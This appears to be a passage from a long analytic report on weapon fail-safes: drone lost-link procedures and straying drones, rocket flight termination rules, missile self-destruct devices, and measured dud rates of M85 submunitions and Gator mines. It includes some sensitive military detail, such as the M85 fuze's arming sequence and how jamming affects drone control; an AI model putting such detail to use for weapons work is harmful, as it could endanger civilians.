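The Shadow's single holding point leaves less to go wrong, although it too becomes outdated if the drone moves to a different area. The drawback of this simplicity is that a Shadow without contact comes down by parachute even if it could have reached its runway.

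### Drones that flew the wrong way

Lost-link procedures exist to guide a drone when nobody can steer it, so when a drone flies in the wrong direction after losing its link, something else has normally failed too.

On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout helicopter about 75 minutes into a test flight. It should have returned to base but veered north-west, according to FlightGlobal. It flew 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, according to a Navy captain's statement in The Register's *Robot Kill-Chopper Goes Rogue above Washington DC!* (2010). It was still about 40 miles from the capital, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The Navy identified a software fault, which according to The Register combined with a user's action to cause the incident.

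Operators took about half an hour to regain control of the Fire Scout helicopter, IEEE Spectrum reported, and according to the Navy the US military nearly sent fighters to intercept it. The built-in procedure had failed, and the operators ended the flight towards Washington by sending a command through another ground control station. If an enemy had been jamming the helicopter, the second station might not have got through either. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights afterwards.

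On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to US Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed aircraft took "proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) added details from a New York Times report on leaked military documents. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile, and the drone's controller, who had regained contact at the last minute, steered it into a mountainside.

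Neither account explains why the procedure had not turned the Reaper round. When this built-in limit failed near a border, the Air Force chose to destroy an expensive aircraft that might have regained contact minutes later, as in fact it did. If the Reaper had crossed, Tajik radar operators would have seen an armed American aircraft entering their country and would have had only Washington's word that nobody had sent it.

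The disappearance of a Shadow drone from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017 is harder to explain. Soldiers lost contact with it during training, searched nearby and concluded that it had probably crashed and broken apart in the area, Army Times reported. On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree in Colorado, about 600 miles (970 km) away. According to Fortune (2017), its normal range is 77 miles, and it must have flown above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges.

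CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* reports that a Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours. To cover 600 miles in that time, it would need to average 67 to 75 miles an hour, which is plausible for a small propeller aircraft, especially with a tailwind. The published range of 77 miles therefore probably reflects the reach of the radio, not how far the drone can fly on its fuel. A commander who treats that range as a limit on where the drone can go may be wrong by a factor of eight.

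If this Shadow had followed the procedure for reserved airspace, it would have circled for an hour and come down by parachute close to its base. The early press accounts don't explain why it didn't. The Army's mistaken conclusion that it had crashed also matters, because nobody warns air traffic along the path of a drone they think has crashed.

Russia lost an S-70, a large stealthy attack drone, on 5 October 2024. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) reports that the drone flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory and that Russia shot it down. Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials as saying that the drone malfunctioned on a test flight and the accompanying fighter destroyed it for safety reasons. Janes noted that the Russian defence ministry had made no official comment. Khomenko's *British Intelligence Labels Downing of Russia's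 "Okhotnik" Drone a Costly Military Blunder* cites the British defence ministry's assessment that Russia had lost control of the aircraft and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands.

The two explanations are compatible, since a malfunction could have caused the loss of control. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) mentions that the drone appeared to be carrying air-to-ground weapons, which makes a routine test less likely but does not rule out a test in combat. None of these accounts offers evidence that Ukraine jammed the drone. If the drone had a working return procedure, jamming the command link alone should have sent it home, so jamming would explain the loss of control only if the navigation system had also failed or the procedure was missing. If Russia meant to deny Ukraine the wreck, it failed, because Ukrainian forces recovered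 large pieces.

A foreign drone's flight path can help a government judge whether it crossed the border by accident. Drifting off course after losing both its link and its navigation is consistent with jamming. A drone that makes a precise series of turns to a defended site is more likely to be following a preloaded route. The flight path cannot settle every case, because a drone mistakenly given the wrong waypoint also flies precisely to the wrong place.

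### What the crash totals count

The most quoted count of major US military drone crashes comes from a Washington Post investigation of 50,000 pages of American accident records. It found 418 worldwide between 11 September 2001 and the end of 2013, AFP (2014) reported. Of these, 194 were Class A accidents, which destroyed the aircraft or did at least $2 million of damage. The other 224 each cost between $500,000 and $2 million, according to Fox News. Records showed that links had been disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of the investigation.

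If "the worst crashes" means Class A accidents, the link was a factor in at least 49 of them. But a lost link can be a symptom of another failure. In June 2015, after the period the Post covered, a fuel leak on a Predator caught fire and damaged the electrical system, data link and flight controls. US Air Force investigators concluded that the damage prevented the aircraft from flying its lost-link route. A count of crashes with a lost link would include this one, although a perfect link would not have saved the Predator.

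The total also leaves out lost links that caused no crash. It would not include the Fire Scout near Washington or any drone that lost contact, flew home and landed. Without the number of lost links, nobody can work out how often the procedure fails. Forty-nine crashes would be a poor record for 500 lost links but a very good one for 50,000.

A second database, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, covers crashes of large military drones since January 2007. It draws on US accident reports, leaked military logs, the Post's data and press reports, and the group warns that it is almost certainly incomplete. Its richest sources are American, so it probably misses more crashes by other countries' drones.

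Some drones disappear after losing their link. A Predator lost its return link in May 2009, and searchers never found it, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another drone disappeared in September 2017, a minute after a new crew took the controls. Controllers checked their radars and a fighter searched the drone's emergency route, but neither found it. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the loss to a link failure of unknown cause.

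In a third case, in July 2011, a Predator was orbiting about 37 km from its launch airfield in Afghanistan when its link failed. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, the aircraft did not fly its emergency mission. When the crew contacted air traffic control three minutes later, controllers could not find the aircraft on radar. The investigators thought this might mean it was no longer flying, in which case the lost-link procedure may have had no chance to start.

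These gaps limit conclusions about causes. Of the drones that strayed, only the 2017 Reaper and the Fire Scout have a published explanation for the wrong course. The Reaper followed an outdated route, and the Fire Scout had a software fault. Wrong preloaded data and faulty software are the best-supported causes of a procedure going wrong, but two cases are a small sample. No enemy interfered in either case. The interference in 2017 came from another American drone, as did the interference on the runway in Kuwait.

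### Weapons on board

The Shadow's procedure and the FAA's list deal with where a drone goes and how its flight ends. On a Predator or Reaper, the limit on attack comes from the control link, which the crew uses both to steer the aircraft and to aim and release its missiles from the ground station. When the link fails, nobody can launch a new attack, but the aircraft keeps flying under its earlier instructions.

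A drone's lost-link route does not affect a missile it has already fired. Suppose a crew fires a laser-guided missile at a vehicle and the link fails ten seconds before impact. The operator can no longer move the laser spot to an empty field if a child walks into view. Whether the missile still hits depends on whether the drone's targeting turret keeps tracking the vehicle by itself.

Unfired missiles stay on a drone that loses its link. The Predator that disappeared in July 2011 was carrying a Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile, and investigators found neither the drone nor the missile. A Predator that crashed in April 2009 after losing contact also had one, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009), although searchers recovered that wreckage. An unfired missile normally has not armed itself, so it is less dangerous than a loitering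 munition that lands with a live fuse. Someone may still find the explosive, however, and if the reports about the S-70's load are correct, that may be the enemy.

An enemy can prevent new attacks by jamming the link, so drone makers have a reason to build weapons that can complete an attack without it.

A lost-link route would not limit attacks by an armed drone that can choose its own targets unless the designer added a rule about weapons. A drone programmed only to fly home could still engage a vehicle that it passes on the way. The designer would also have to decide when the rule takes effect. If it disables the weapons at the first missed signal, an enemy can interrupt an attack by jamming the link for a fraction of a second. If it disables them only after a 15-second timeout like the Shadow's, the drone can still fire for 15 seconds after its crew has lost the ability to stop it.

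## Flight termination rules

Rocket ranges have detailed rules for how long a vehicle may fly without contact before something on board stops it. Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight, by cutting the engine or firing an explosive charge, to protect people outside a permitted area. For decades a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track and sent the command by radio. Some rockets now carry a computer that decides when to end the flight, so the limit can be enforced without a radio command.

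In the United States, the FAA licenses commercial launches, and its *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) explains one acceptable way to write the rules. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) covers the equipment and applies at US military and NASA ranges. Esrange, in northern Sweden, follows an earlier edition with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

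### From position to impact point

The onboard computer needs the rocket's position and velocity. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources, such as satellite navigation and an inertial system, and allows tracking gaps of no more than three seconds. If the rocket also steers by the inertial system, the computer must check that system against an independent source after every critical flight event.

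The computer uses these data to calculate the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. Suppose a rocket is 40 km up, climbing at 800 m/s and moving forward at 1,000 m/s. Ignoring air resistance, it would land about 200 seconds after its thrust stopped, some 200 km ahead. A limit on the rocket's current position would be of little use, because the wreckage could already be bound for a town by the time the rocket crossed it.

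Under a typical rule, therefore, the flight is ended if the impact point crosses a boundary on the map. Like a munition's geofence, the boundary needs a safety margin. The FAA has planners estimate a debris footprint, an area that contains all the dangerous fragments with at least 97 per cent confidence, and widen it to include nearby ground where a fragment could still injure someone. Planners also allow for delay. The hardware usually takes less than a second to respond, and a human safety officer, if there is one, usually takes longest. If the impact point is moving at 5 km/s, each second of delay shifts the wreckage by 5 km.

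Other rules apply at a gate, which the FAA calls a conditional limit. For example, before the danger area reaches a continent, the computer checks whether measurements such as tank pressure and acceleration are within their expected ranges, and it ends the flight at the gate if they are not. A munition could have a similar rule that lets it enter a second search area only if its navigation and camera are working properly.

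The FAA also says that ending a flight should never put the public at greater risk than letting it continue. A rocket that takes off on the wrong heading may therefore keep flying along a path its operator never intended, provided the risk along that path is acceptable. The FAA's example is an Ariane 5 that took off on the wrong heading in January 2018 because of a software input error and kept flying.

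The computer's decision to end a flight must be irrevocable. The Range Commanders Council requires the system to stop all propulsion that could reach a protected area. The system normally breaks open the pressure casing of solid-fuel motors and disperses liquid fuel, without detonating either. Fragments still fall, so the system reduces and moves the danger but does not remove it.

### When the tracking data disappear

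If all tracking data disappear, the computer cannot determine whether a sensor has failed on a healthy rocket or the rocket is out of control. Destroying a healthy rocket endangers ships and aircraft below, while waiting could let a faulty one reach a city. The FAA's solution is a countdown that starts when the data are lost and ends the flight at zero. Its length depends on how soon the rocket could do harm.

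To set the time limit, engineers simulate many failures from each stage of a normal flight and measure how long each takes to bring the rocket to a boundary. They discard failures in which the rocket would break up before reaching the boundary, then take the shortest of the remaining times and usually round it down to whole seconds.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the boundary lies 30 km to the side of the planned line of impact points and the rocket is accelerating at 20 m/s². If its thrust swings 30 degrees off course, the sideways acceleration is 10 m/s², and if it swings 90 degrees, all 20 m/s² is sideways. With a sideways acceleration *a* and a remaining fall time *T*, the impact point moves sideways after *t* seconds by about:

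distance = aTt + ½at²

The first term is large because the rocket keeps drifting sideways all the way down. Suppose also that a 90-degree swing tears the rocket apart within three seconds in the thicker air early in the flight, but that the air later is too thin to break it up.

| Remaining fall time | 30-degree swing reaches boundary | 90-degree swing reaches boundary | Allowed data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
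| 200 seconds | 14.5 seconds | 7.4 seconds, but the rocket breaks up first | 14 seconds |
| 400 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 3 seconds |

A three-second countdown may be too short. The FAA says the countdown should be long enough for tracking to recover, with 99 per cent confidence, in an otherwise normal flight. If satellite navigation needs five seconds to recover, a three-second countdown would destroy healthy rockets. The engineers can refine the analysis, change the mission or move the boundary, which in this example would have to be just over 40 km away.

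The countdown also depends on what the rocket was doing when the data was lost. If it had already left its normal path, the simplest approach allows only the time that tracking normally takes to return, usually a second or less. If it was outside every path that could achieve something useful, the flight should end at once, unless the danger area covers a populated place. If it was flying normally over a populated area, the countdown runs until a few seconds after it should have left that area.

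The same method would be very strict for the loitering munition in its 10 km box. At 100 km/h, the munition could reach the edge in 36 seconds from 1 km away, or in three minutes from the centre. The growing safety margin calculated earlier let it search for up to 82 minutes without a position fix, because that calculation assumed a working autopilot and a slowly growing position error. The range rule assumes that whatever cut off the data may also have broken the steering.

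Rockets and drones that rely on radio commands can have a comparable limit. A fail-safe receiver starts a timer when the expected signal stops and ends the flight if the signal does not return before the timer runs out. The Range Commanders Council also requires a remotely piloted aircraft without an autopilot to become unstable when it loses its control link, so that it comes down inside the evacuated area. A Reaper drone that loses its link instead tries to fly home.

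### One failure in a thousand

The Range Commanders Council requires a flight termination system to have a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers would need 2,995 successful tests in a row to demonstrate this by testing alone, since a system that failed once in a thousand attempts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Nobody runs that many tests, and the standard instead counts the requirement as met if the system follows its design rules, its components pass their tests and the whole system passes checks before flight. The figure is therefore based on engineering judgment about the parts and how they fit together rather than on a measured failure rate.

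The design rules rely heavily on duplication because no single failure may disable the system, with exceptions for passive parts such as antennas. Duplication can also make false alarms more likely, so the standard allows two fail-safe receivers to be connected so that neither ends the flight until both detect a fault. If each gave a false alarm on one flight in 100, and the errors were independent, a system in which either could act would wrongly destroy about one rocket in 50. Requiring both would reduce this to one in 10,000, but if each also missed one real fault in 100, the pair would miss nearly one in 50. A termination command still works in either arrangement.

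The FAA requires a highly reliable system only if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties (one for every 100 such failures) outside areas the operator controls. If the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding class of system is enough. A May 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives guidance for that class, with tests similar to those of the Range Commanders Council.

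### Starship

A termination system can work as designed and still not end the flight promptly, as happened on the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship on 20 April 2023. The rocket lost several engines and then its steering, and began to tumble. The onboard system issued the destruct command and the charges fired, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, estimated that the rocket held together for about 40 seconds before breaking up over the Gulf of Mexico.

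Under FAA guidance, a termination is complete when the impact point stops moving or the thrust reaches zero, and planners must include the whole delay up to that moment when they place the boundaries. A boundary that assumed an immediate break-up would have been much too close. The weak point was how the explosives affected a very large and strong structure, which testing the detonators alone would not have revealed.

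SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the second flight, in November 2023. On that flight the upper stage's engines shut down early, the onboard computer detected that the stage had violated a flight rule, and the stage broke up. One success is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the failure rate is as low as one in a thousand.

### Missiles that flew on

Many surface-to-air missiles also have a self-destruct device, meant to keep a missile that misses its target from coming down with a live warhead. Unlike the radio command in Moorer's plan for Haiphong, this onboard device can act without a message, for instance when a timer runs out or the guidance signal disappears.

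During a Ukrainian air-defence exercise in Crimea on 4 October 2001, a long-range S-200 missile flew past its target drone and exploded near a Siberia Airlines Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, killing all 78 people on board. Investigators concluded that another missile had already destroyed the drone. A timer set for the missile's maximum flight time would not have helped, because the airliner was within range. The crash could have been prevented if the missile had been designed to destroy itself when its original target disappeared, or if the crew had switched off the ground radar it was following.

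On 1 July 2019, a missile fell near a village in northern Cyprus, hurting nobody. Turkish Cypriot officials said it was probably a Syrian air-defence missile that had missed during an Israeli air raid. It had no target left, so a working self-destruct timer would have been enough to stop it from reaching the ground intact.

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village about 6 km from the border. Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile, which Kyiv at first disputed. Until they reached that view, governments had to consider whether Russia had struck a NATO member. A missile flying at 1 km/s covers 6 km in six seconds, so even a timer set to destroy it ten seconds after a miss might have been too slow.

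Public accounts do not establish whether the self-destruct devices in these three missiles failed when triggered or were never triggered. The difference matters to designers because better detonators would solve only the first problem.

### Whether to put the devices on combat missiles

The case for self-destruction is strong for surface-to-air missiles because the device acts after the missile has missed. The defender loses little unless the device fires too early and destroys a missile that would have hit. The fragments may still kill someone, especially over the city the missile was defending, but an intact warhead is usually more dangerous.

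Any device that can stop a missile aimed at a ground target may also stop an attack that the commander still wants. On a test range, an unnecessary termination wastes a rocket. The Range Commanders Council accepts that risk for fail-safe systems if the operator also accepts it and the public stays safe. In war, the same fault could leave an enemy launcher free to fire.

A range controls the radio conditions around a launch, and the standard requires a command signal at least 12 decibels, or about 16 times, stronger than the receiver needs. Nobody can guarantee such a signal over enemy territory. If a missile needed a signal to keep flying, the enemy could stop it with a jammer.

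American intercontinental nuclear missiles carry destruct equipment on test flights, but deployed ones are not known to. Supporters of fitting it argue that an accidental or unauthorised launch could kill millions of people and start a war, and that there is otherwise no way to undo it. Opponents worry more about an enemy obtaining the codes than about ordinary faults. If 400 missiles were launched, a device that wrongly fired on one flight in 1,000 would destroy 0.4 missiles on average, while an enemy with a stolen master code could destroy all 400. A separate code for each missile would reduce that danger. A leader might also launch more readily on an uncertain warning if he believed he could change his mind.

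A destruct device on the rocket could stop an intercontinental missile only during the first few minutes of its roughly 30-minute flight, while the engines burn. After that the warheads separate, and destroying the spent rocket does not stop them. A commander would have to discover the error within those minutes, or the warheads would need their own receivers and explosive charges.

A device that works like an autonomous range system and has no radio would avoid much of the objection about codes. An onboard computer could use inertial navigation, which an enemy cannot jam, to detect that a missile had strayed from its planned course and then destroy it. The device would add weight and some risk of a false alarm. It could prevent a faulty missile from hitting the wrong country, but it would not stop one launched on a false warning, because that missile would be on its planned course.

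## Self-destruct failure rates in tests and in the field

When the loitering munition's four hours run out, a device has to make its warhead safe, and the example has so far assumed that this device works. Armed forces know most about such devices from mines and from submunitions, the small bombs that a shell, rocket or cluster bomb scatters over an area. They use both by the thousand, so even a low failure rate leaves many duds, munitions that failed to explode. Clearance teams can count the duds, so the failure rate in the field can be compared with the rate the manufacturer promised.

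### How the devices work and fail

The M85 is a 292-gram Israeli submunition that explodes when it hits the ground. It has a backup fuze that should fire it if the first fails, and Human Rights Watch reported that experts had praised it as among the most reliable submunitions in existence. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined the mechanism step by step in *M85*.

An artillery shell carries 49 M85 bomblets and opens a few hundred metres above the target. The shell's spin throws the bomblets outwards and pushes a locking pin out of each fuze. A ribbon unfurls in the wind, and its drag unscrews the striker, the pin that will hit the detonator. A small slide then moves the detonator sideways until it lies under the striker, which arms the bomblet. The same movement lights a delay charge that burns for 15 seconds. On landing, the striker should hit the detonator. If the bomblet does not explode,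 the delay charge should fire the detonator five to seven seconds after landing.

This design is weak because the back-up needs almost everything that the main fuze needs. If the slide sticks or the detonator they share is faulty, neither works. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either fuze is ready. For example, one bomblet can bend the fuze of the next as they leave the shell, or fragments from a bomblet that explodes in the air can hit its neighbours. Even in an armed bomblet, the delay charge can go out before it reaches the detonator.

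American scatterable mines use an electronic timer instead. According to an Army field manual quoted in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), each mine receives two signals at launch, a physical one such as spin and an electronic one that also starts the self-destruct timer. The mine then tests its circuits, and about 0.5 per cent fail the test and blow up at once. The others blow up when 80 to 100 per cent of the set time has passed, so a four-hour mine may explode after three hours and 12 minutes.

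If the timer fails, the battery should still run flat within 90 to 120 days, after which the mine can no longer detect a target or fire. This back-up, called self-deactivation, is better than the M85's because no part has to work at a particular moment, but it is slow.

A mine can also fail to arm, and its self-destruct timer may then not be running. In tests of the Gator, a cluster bomb that scatters mines from aircraft, 3 per cent of the anti-tank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. Seven dispensers failed in 58 tests. One anti-tank mine did not activate when a target triggered it but did when someone picked it up and shook it.

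### The treaty standard

States adopted *Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1996. It requires mines to comply strictly with a technical annex. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

Under the annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation device, and no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days. If an army lays 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month, but no more than ten after four months. If the self-destruct devices only just meet the standard, the self-deactivation devices must disable at least 99 of every 100 mines that fail to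 self-destruct.

The standard applies only to activated mines, so one that never armed does not count as a failure. A mine with a flat battery counts as a success. Submunitions like the M85 are outside these rules because they are designed to explode on impact rather than when a victim sets them off.

### What a clean test can prove

The figure of 2,995 successful tests that a flight termination system would need comes from a general rule. If each of *n* devices fails with probability *p*, the chance that none fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this chance falls to 5 per cent once *n* times *p* reaches about 3. A test of *n* devices with no failures therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

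| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

According to King and colleagues, a tester who wants to support a failure rate of 0.06 per cent needs to test 4,992 devices if none fail, 7,905 if one fails and 10,491 if two fail.

The US Department of Defense says that its mines self-destruct with 99.99 per cent reliability, or one failure in 10,000. It bases this on tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, none of which remained live afterwards. A test of that size with no live mines left supports a failure rate below about one in 22,000, so the sample was more than large enough for the department's figure. The department also claims that self-deactivation is over 99.999 per cent reliable. The sample is too small to establish that, and most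 of the mines presumably blew up before their batteries ran flat.

The rule also assumes that the devices fail independently and that the tests resemble the conditions of use. The 49 bomblets in one shell share the same spin, so they may fail together if it is too fast. In that case, 9,800 bomblets from 200 shells provide less evidence than 9,800 independent trials would. A larger sample can't correct for differences between the proving ground and the battlefield.

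### The M85 in tests and in war

The published failure rates for the M85 differ by a factor of about 200:

| Evidence | Failure rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's claim | 0.06% | Counts only armed duds |
| British assumption for Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | Comes from tests at acceptance |
| British test in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% | Hard, flat test range |
| Earlier Norwegian test | 2.04% | Hard, flat test range |
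| Norwegian test, 2006 (104 of 9,408) | 1.11% | Hard, flat test range |
| Soldier's estimate, Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% | One person's recollection |
| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6–12.2% | Includes only sites with duds |

British forces fired 102,802 M85s in 2003, mostly around Basra. A Norwegian military bomb-disposal expert who worked there recalled two or three duds for each shell, and sometimes four, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total. Nobody recorded the clearance systematically, so the estimate cannot be checked.

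Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006 but has not said how many. Human Rights Watch reports that clearance teams there had removed 6,892 by 18 January 2008. That total is not enough to calculate a failure rate, since 6,892 is about 10 per cent of 69,000 bomblets or 1 per cent of 689,000. The total may also be too high, because clearance workers often used the name M85 for a nearly identical bomblet with no self-destruct device.

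King and colleagues avoided needing the missing number by studying individual strikes. A team from Norwegian People's Aid searched each site on and below the surface and recorded every dud. The researchers then estimated how many shells had opened there from the parts left behind, chiefly the base units that extend a shell's range, and multiplied by 49, the number of submunitions in each shell. At one site they found 19 duds and four base units. One of the units had probably come from a neighbouring strike, but they assumed four shells, which gave a failure rate of 9.6 per cent. With three shells the rate would have been 12.9 per cent. The other two sites had 17 duds from three shells and six from one.

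Because the sample is small, six duds among 49 bomblets are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 25 per cent. The three sites together had 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7 per cent. This estimate is firmer, but it still comes from only eight shells.

The choice of sites is a more serious problem. Clearance organisations reported only places where somebody had found a dud, so the sample excluded any strike in which every bomblet exploded. The researchers acknowledge this but do not estimate its effect. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent and each strike were a single shell, 61 per cent of strikes would leave no duds and go unreported. The other 39 per cent would average about 1.3 duds each, a failure rate of 2.6 per cent. This selection could therefore make a 1 per cent failure rate appear two or three times higher, but it could not by itself produce a rate of 10 per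 cent.

The study is also conservative in that it excludes three other shells at one of the sites, which hit the ground unopened or opened too low and left 43 duds among 147 bomblets. King and colleagues left them out to measure failures of the bomblet rather than the shell, but farmers have to deal with duds from both.

### Duds that never armed

The maker's claimed 0.06 per cent is a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds that had armed. The Norwegian test of 2006 was fairly close to that claim, with nine armed duds among 9,408 bomblets, or 0.1 per cent. In Lebanon about half the duds were armed, which gives a hazardous dud rate of around 5 per cent.

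Distinguishing unarmed duds from armed ones is useful only if the unarmed ones are safe, so Norwegian researchers tested some. They put 93 unarmed M85s from their own trials into cement mixers, one at a time and for up to 30 minutes, to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen exploded, though the researchers had expected none to. In a separate test with inert bomblets, a single hammer blow could be enough to arm one. A cement mixer is harsher than a field, but villagers do pick up duds and drive away with them. One boy in Lebanon carried an M85 about 250 metres to the village rubbish dump.

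The M85 bomblet was designed to self-destruct within 15 seconds, but one that fails to do so can kill long after the attack. On 5 April 2007, almost eight months after the fighting in Lebanon ended, a woman in the village of Aynata disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden, and it killed her.

### Why tests flatter

The Norwegian range is flat sand and gravel, on which the impact fuze works very well, so the trial hardly tested the self-destruct device. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 95 never armed, and only 35 of the others failed to explode on impact and needed the device. The device detonated 26 of these, a success rate of 74 per cent. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11.

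The back-up would matter more on soft ground. Suppose mud or thick vegetation cushioned the landing enough that 10 per cent of armed bomblets failed to explode on impact. A back-up that worked 74 per cent of the time would leave 2.6 per cent of the armed bomblets as duds. With the 1 per cent that never armed, the total would be about 3.6 per cent, more than three times the result on gravel.

Soft ground does not explain the failures in Lebanon, where the sites were mostly hard and stony. About half the duds there had never armed, and the ground cannot affect arming because it happens in the air. Roughly 5 per cent of the bomblets in Lebanon failed to arm, compared with 1 per cent in Norway.

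A likelier cause is the force with which the gun fires the shell. In the Norwegian test, the failure rate was 0.92 per cent for shells fired at 636 m/s and 1.47 per cent at 791 m/s. A faster shell spins faster, which bends parts in the fuze and makes the bomblets scrape against each other on the way out. Israel has guns with longer barrels that can fire shells at 930 m/s, faster than any in the Norwegian test. King and colleagues could not establish which charge the Israeli crews used, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

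Age may have contributed, because the chemicals in a delay charge deteriorate faster than the metal parts. The bomblets in the Norwegian test were eight or nine years old, and those in Lebanon were about 16. King and colleagues doubt that age mattered much, because Israel had stored its ammunition well. Badly stored ammunition could have a higher failure rate.

Test crews also have time to set each shell's fuze correctly. A tired crew under fire may set it so that the shell opens too low for the bomblets to arm, or too high. If it opens above about 700 metres, the delay charge can burn out before the bomblet lands, and the bomblet explodes in the air.

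The differences between tests and field use are hard to remove completely. A test in a swamp would be more realistic, but testers would have to dig every dud out of the mud to learn why it failed. Norway suspended its trial for a day because the noise of high wind interfered with the microphones that counted the explosions.

Norway, which had set itself a maximum failure rate of 1 per cent on any ground and in any climate, extended its moratorium on the weapons after the 2006 test. According to Norwegian People's Aid, King and colleagues' findings fed into the negotiations on the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which did not exempt submunitions with self-destruct devices. The organisation has since rejected again the claim that any manufacturer can achieve 1 per cent in combat, in a notice that cites Lithuania's September 2024 decision to leave the treaty. It adds that even a 1 per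 cent failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

### American mines in the Gulf War

The 1991 war against Iraq was the largest combat use of American self-destructing mines. The services reported laying 117,634, almost all of them Gators. At the claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have remained.

After the war, Kuwait paid an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. GAO reports that the company recorded 1,977 American scatterable mines in that sector that had not destroyed themselves, about 165 times the number expected to fail in the whole war.

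The company's count has problems. It listed 746 artillery-delivered anti-tank mines, but the services reported firing only 432, and none of the model the company named. It also listed 185 artillery-delivered anti-personnel mines, which is 43 per cent of those the services said they fired and an implausibly high failure rate for any mine. Either the clearance workers misidentified some objects or the services fired more mines than they recorded. When the department objected to the company's data, GAO replied that the department had supplied no alternative figures.

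Excluding the doubtful categories leaves 1,046 of 116,770 Gator mines, or 0.9 per cent, which is still about 90 times the claimed rate. This figure is a minimum because GAO could not obtain counts from the other six sectors or from Iraq, and shifting sand had buried some mines.

The claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 is not credible even if aircraft dropped more mines than the records show. The Air Force did fail to report some Gator missions, but at that rate aircraft would have had to drop over ten million Gator mines to leave 1,046 duds. The entire American stockpile in 1990 held fewer than 700,000.

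Misidentification could reconcile the count with the claimed failure rate only if clearance workers had been wrong about more than nine in ten of the Gators. About 150 of the company's roughly 500 employees were retired American bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid the company by area cleared, not by item, so it had no obvious reason to inflate the count. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines visited and judged its recording accurate. The Department of Defense nevertheless told GAO that the report's "basic flaw" was that it made assertions and speculations that, in GAO's summary of the department's comments, were "not based on fact".

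Both figures may be roughly right if they measure different things. The proving-ground figure covers mines that stayed live, while the clearance teams counted every mine that had not blown up, including any that never armed. In the Gator tests, 3 to 5 per cent of mines did not arm, which is more than enough to account for 1,046. The Army's field manual gives a similar range, with 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines failing to self-destruct as intended. On this reading, most of the unexploded mines in Kuwait had never armed.

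That would reassure the department more than a soldier who finds a mine, because he can't tell from a distance whether it ever armed. The clearance workers treated all the mines as dangerous. They also reported hearing what they took to be Gator mines exploding with no apparent cause over a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died, and guessed that the desert heat had set them off. If they were right, self-deactivation had left these mines unable to detect a vehicle but still able to explode.

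The treaty standard would probably have allowed many of these failures. The company found 841 of the 27,535 anti-personnel Gators, or 3 per cent, well below the 10 per cent that the later protocol allows after 30 days. The protocol would also have allowed only 28 to remain in working order after 120 days, but nobody tested how many of the 841 still worked.

Later tests were less favourable to the Pentagon than the proving-ground figure. An Army study in July 2000 found that the artillery-delivered anti-tank mine had a dud rate of over 7 per cent with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones. In a test of another system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Twenty-four of those never armed, six exploded early, one exploded late and one remained dangerous.

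American bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching a Gator dud. This is the longest self-destruct time, 15 days, plus a safety margin of about 50 percent. A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that many officers had said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations, whatever the timer setting.

### Submunitions without a back-up

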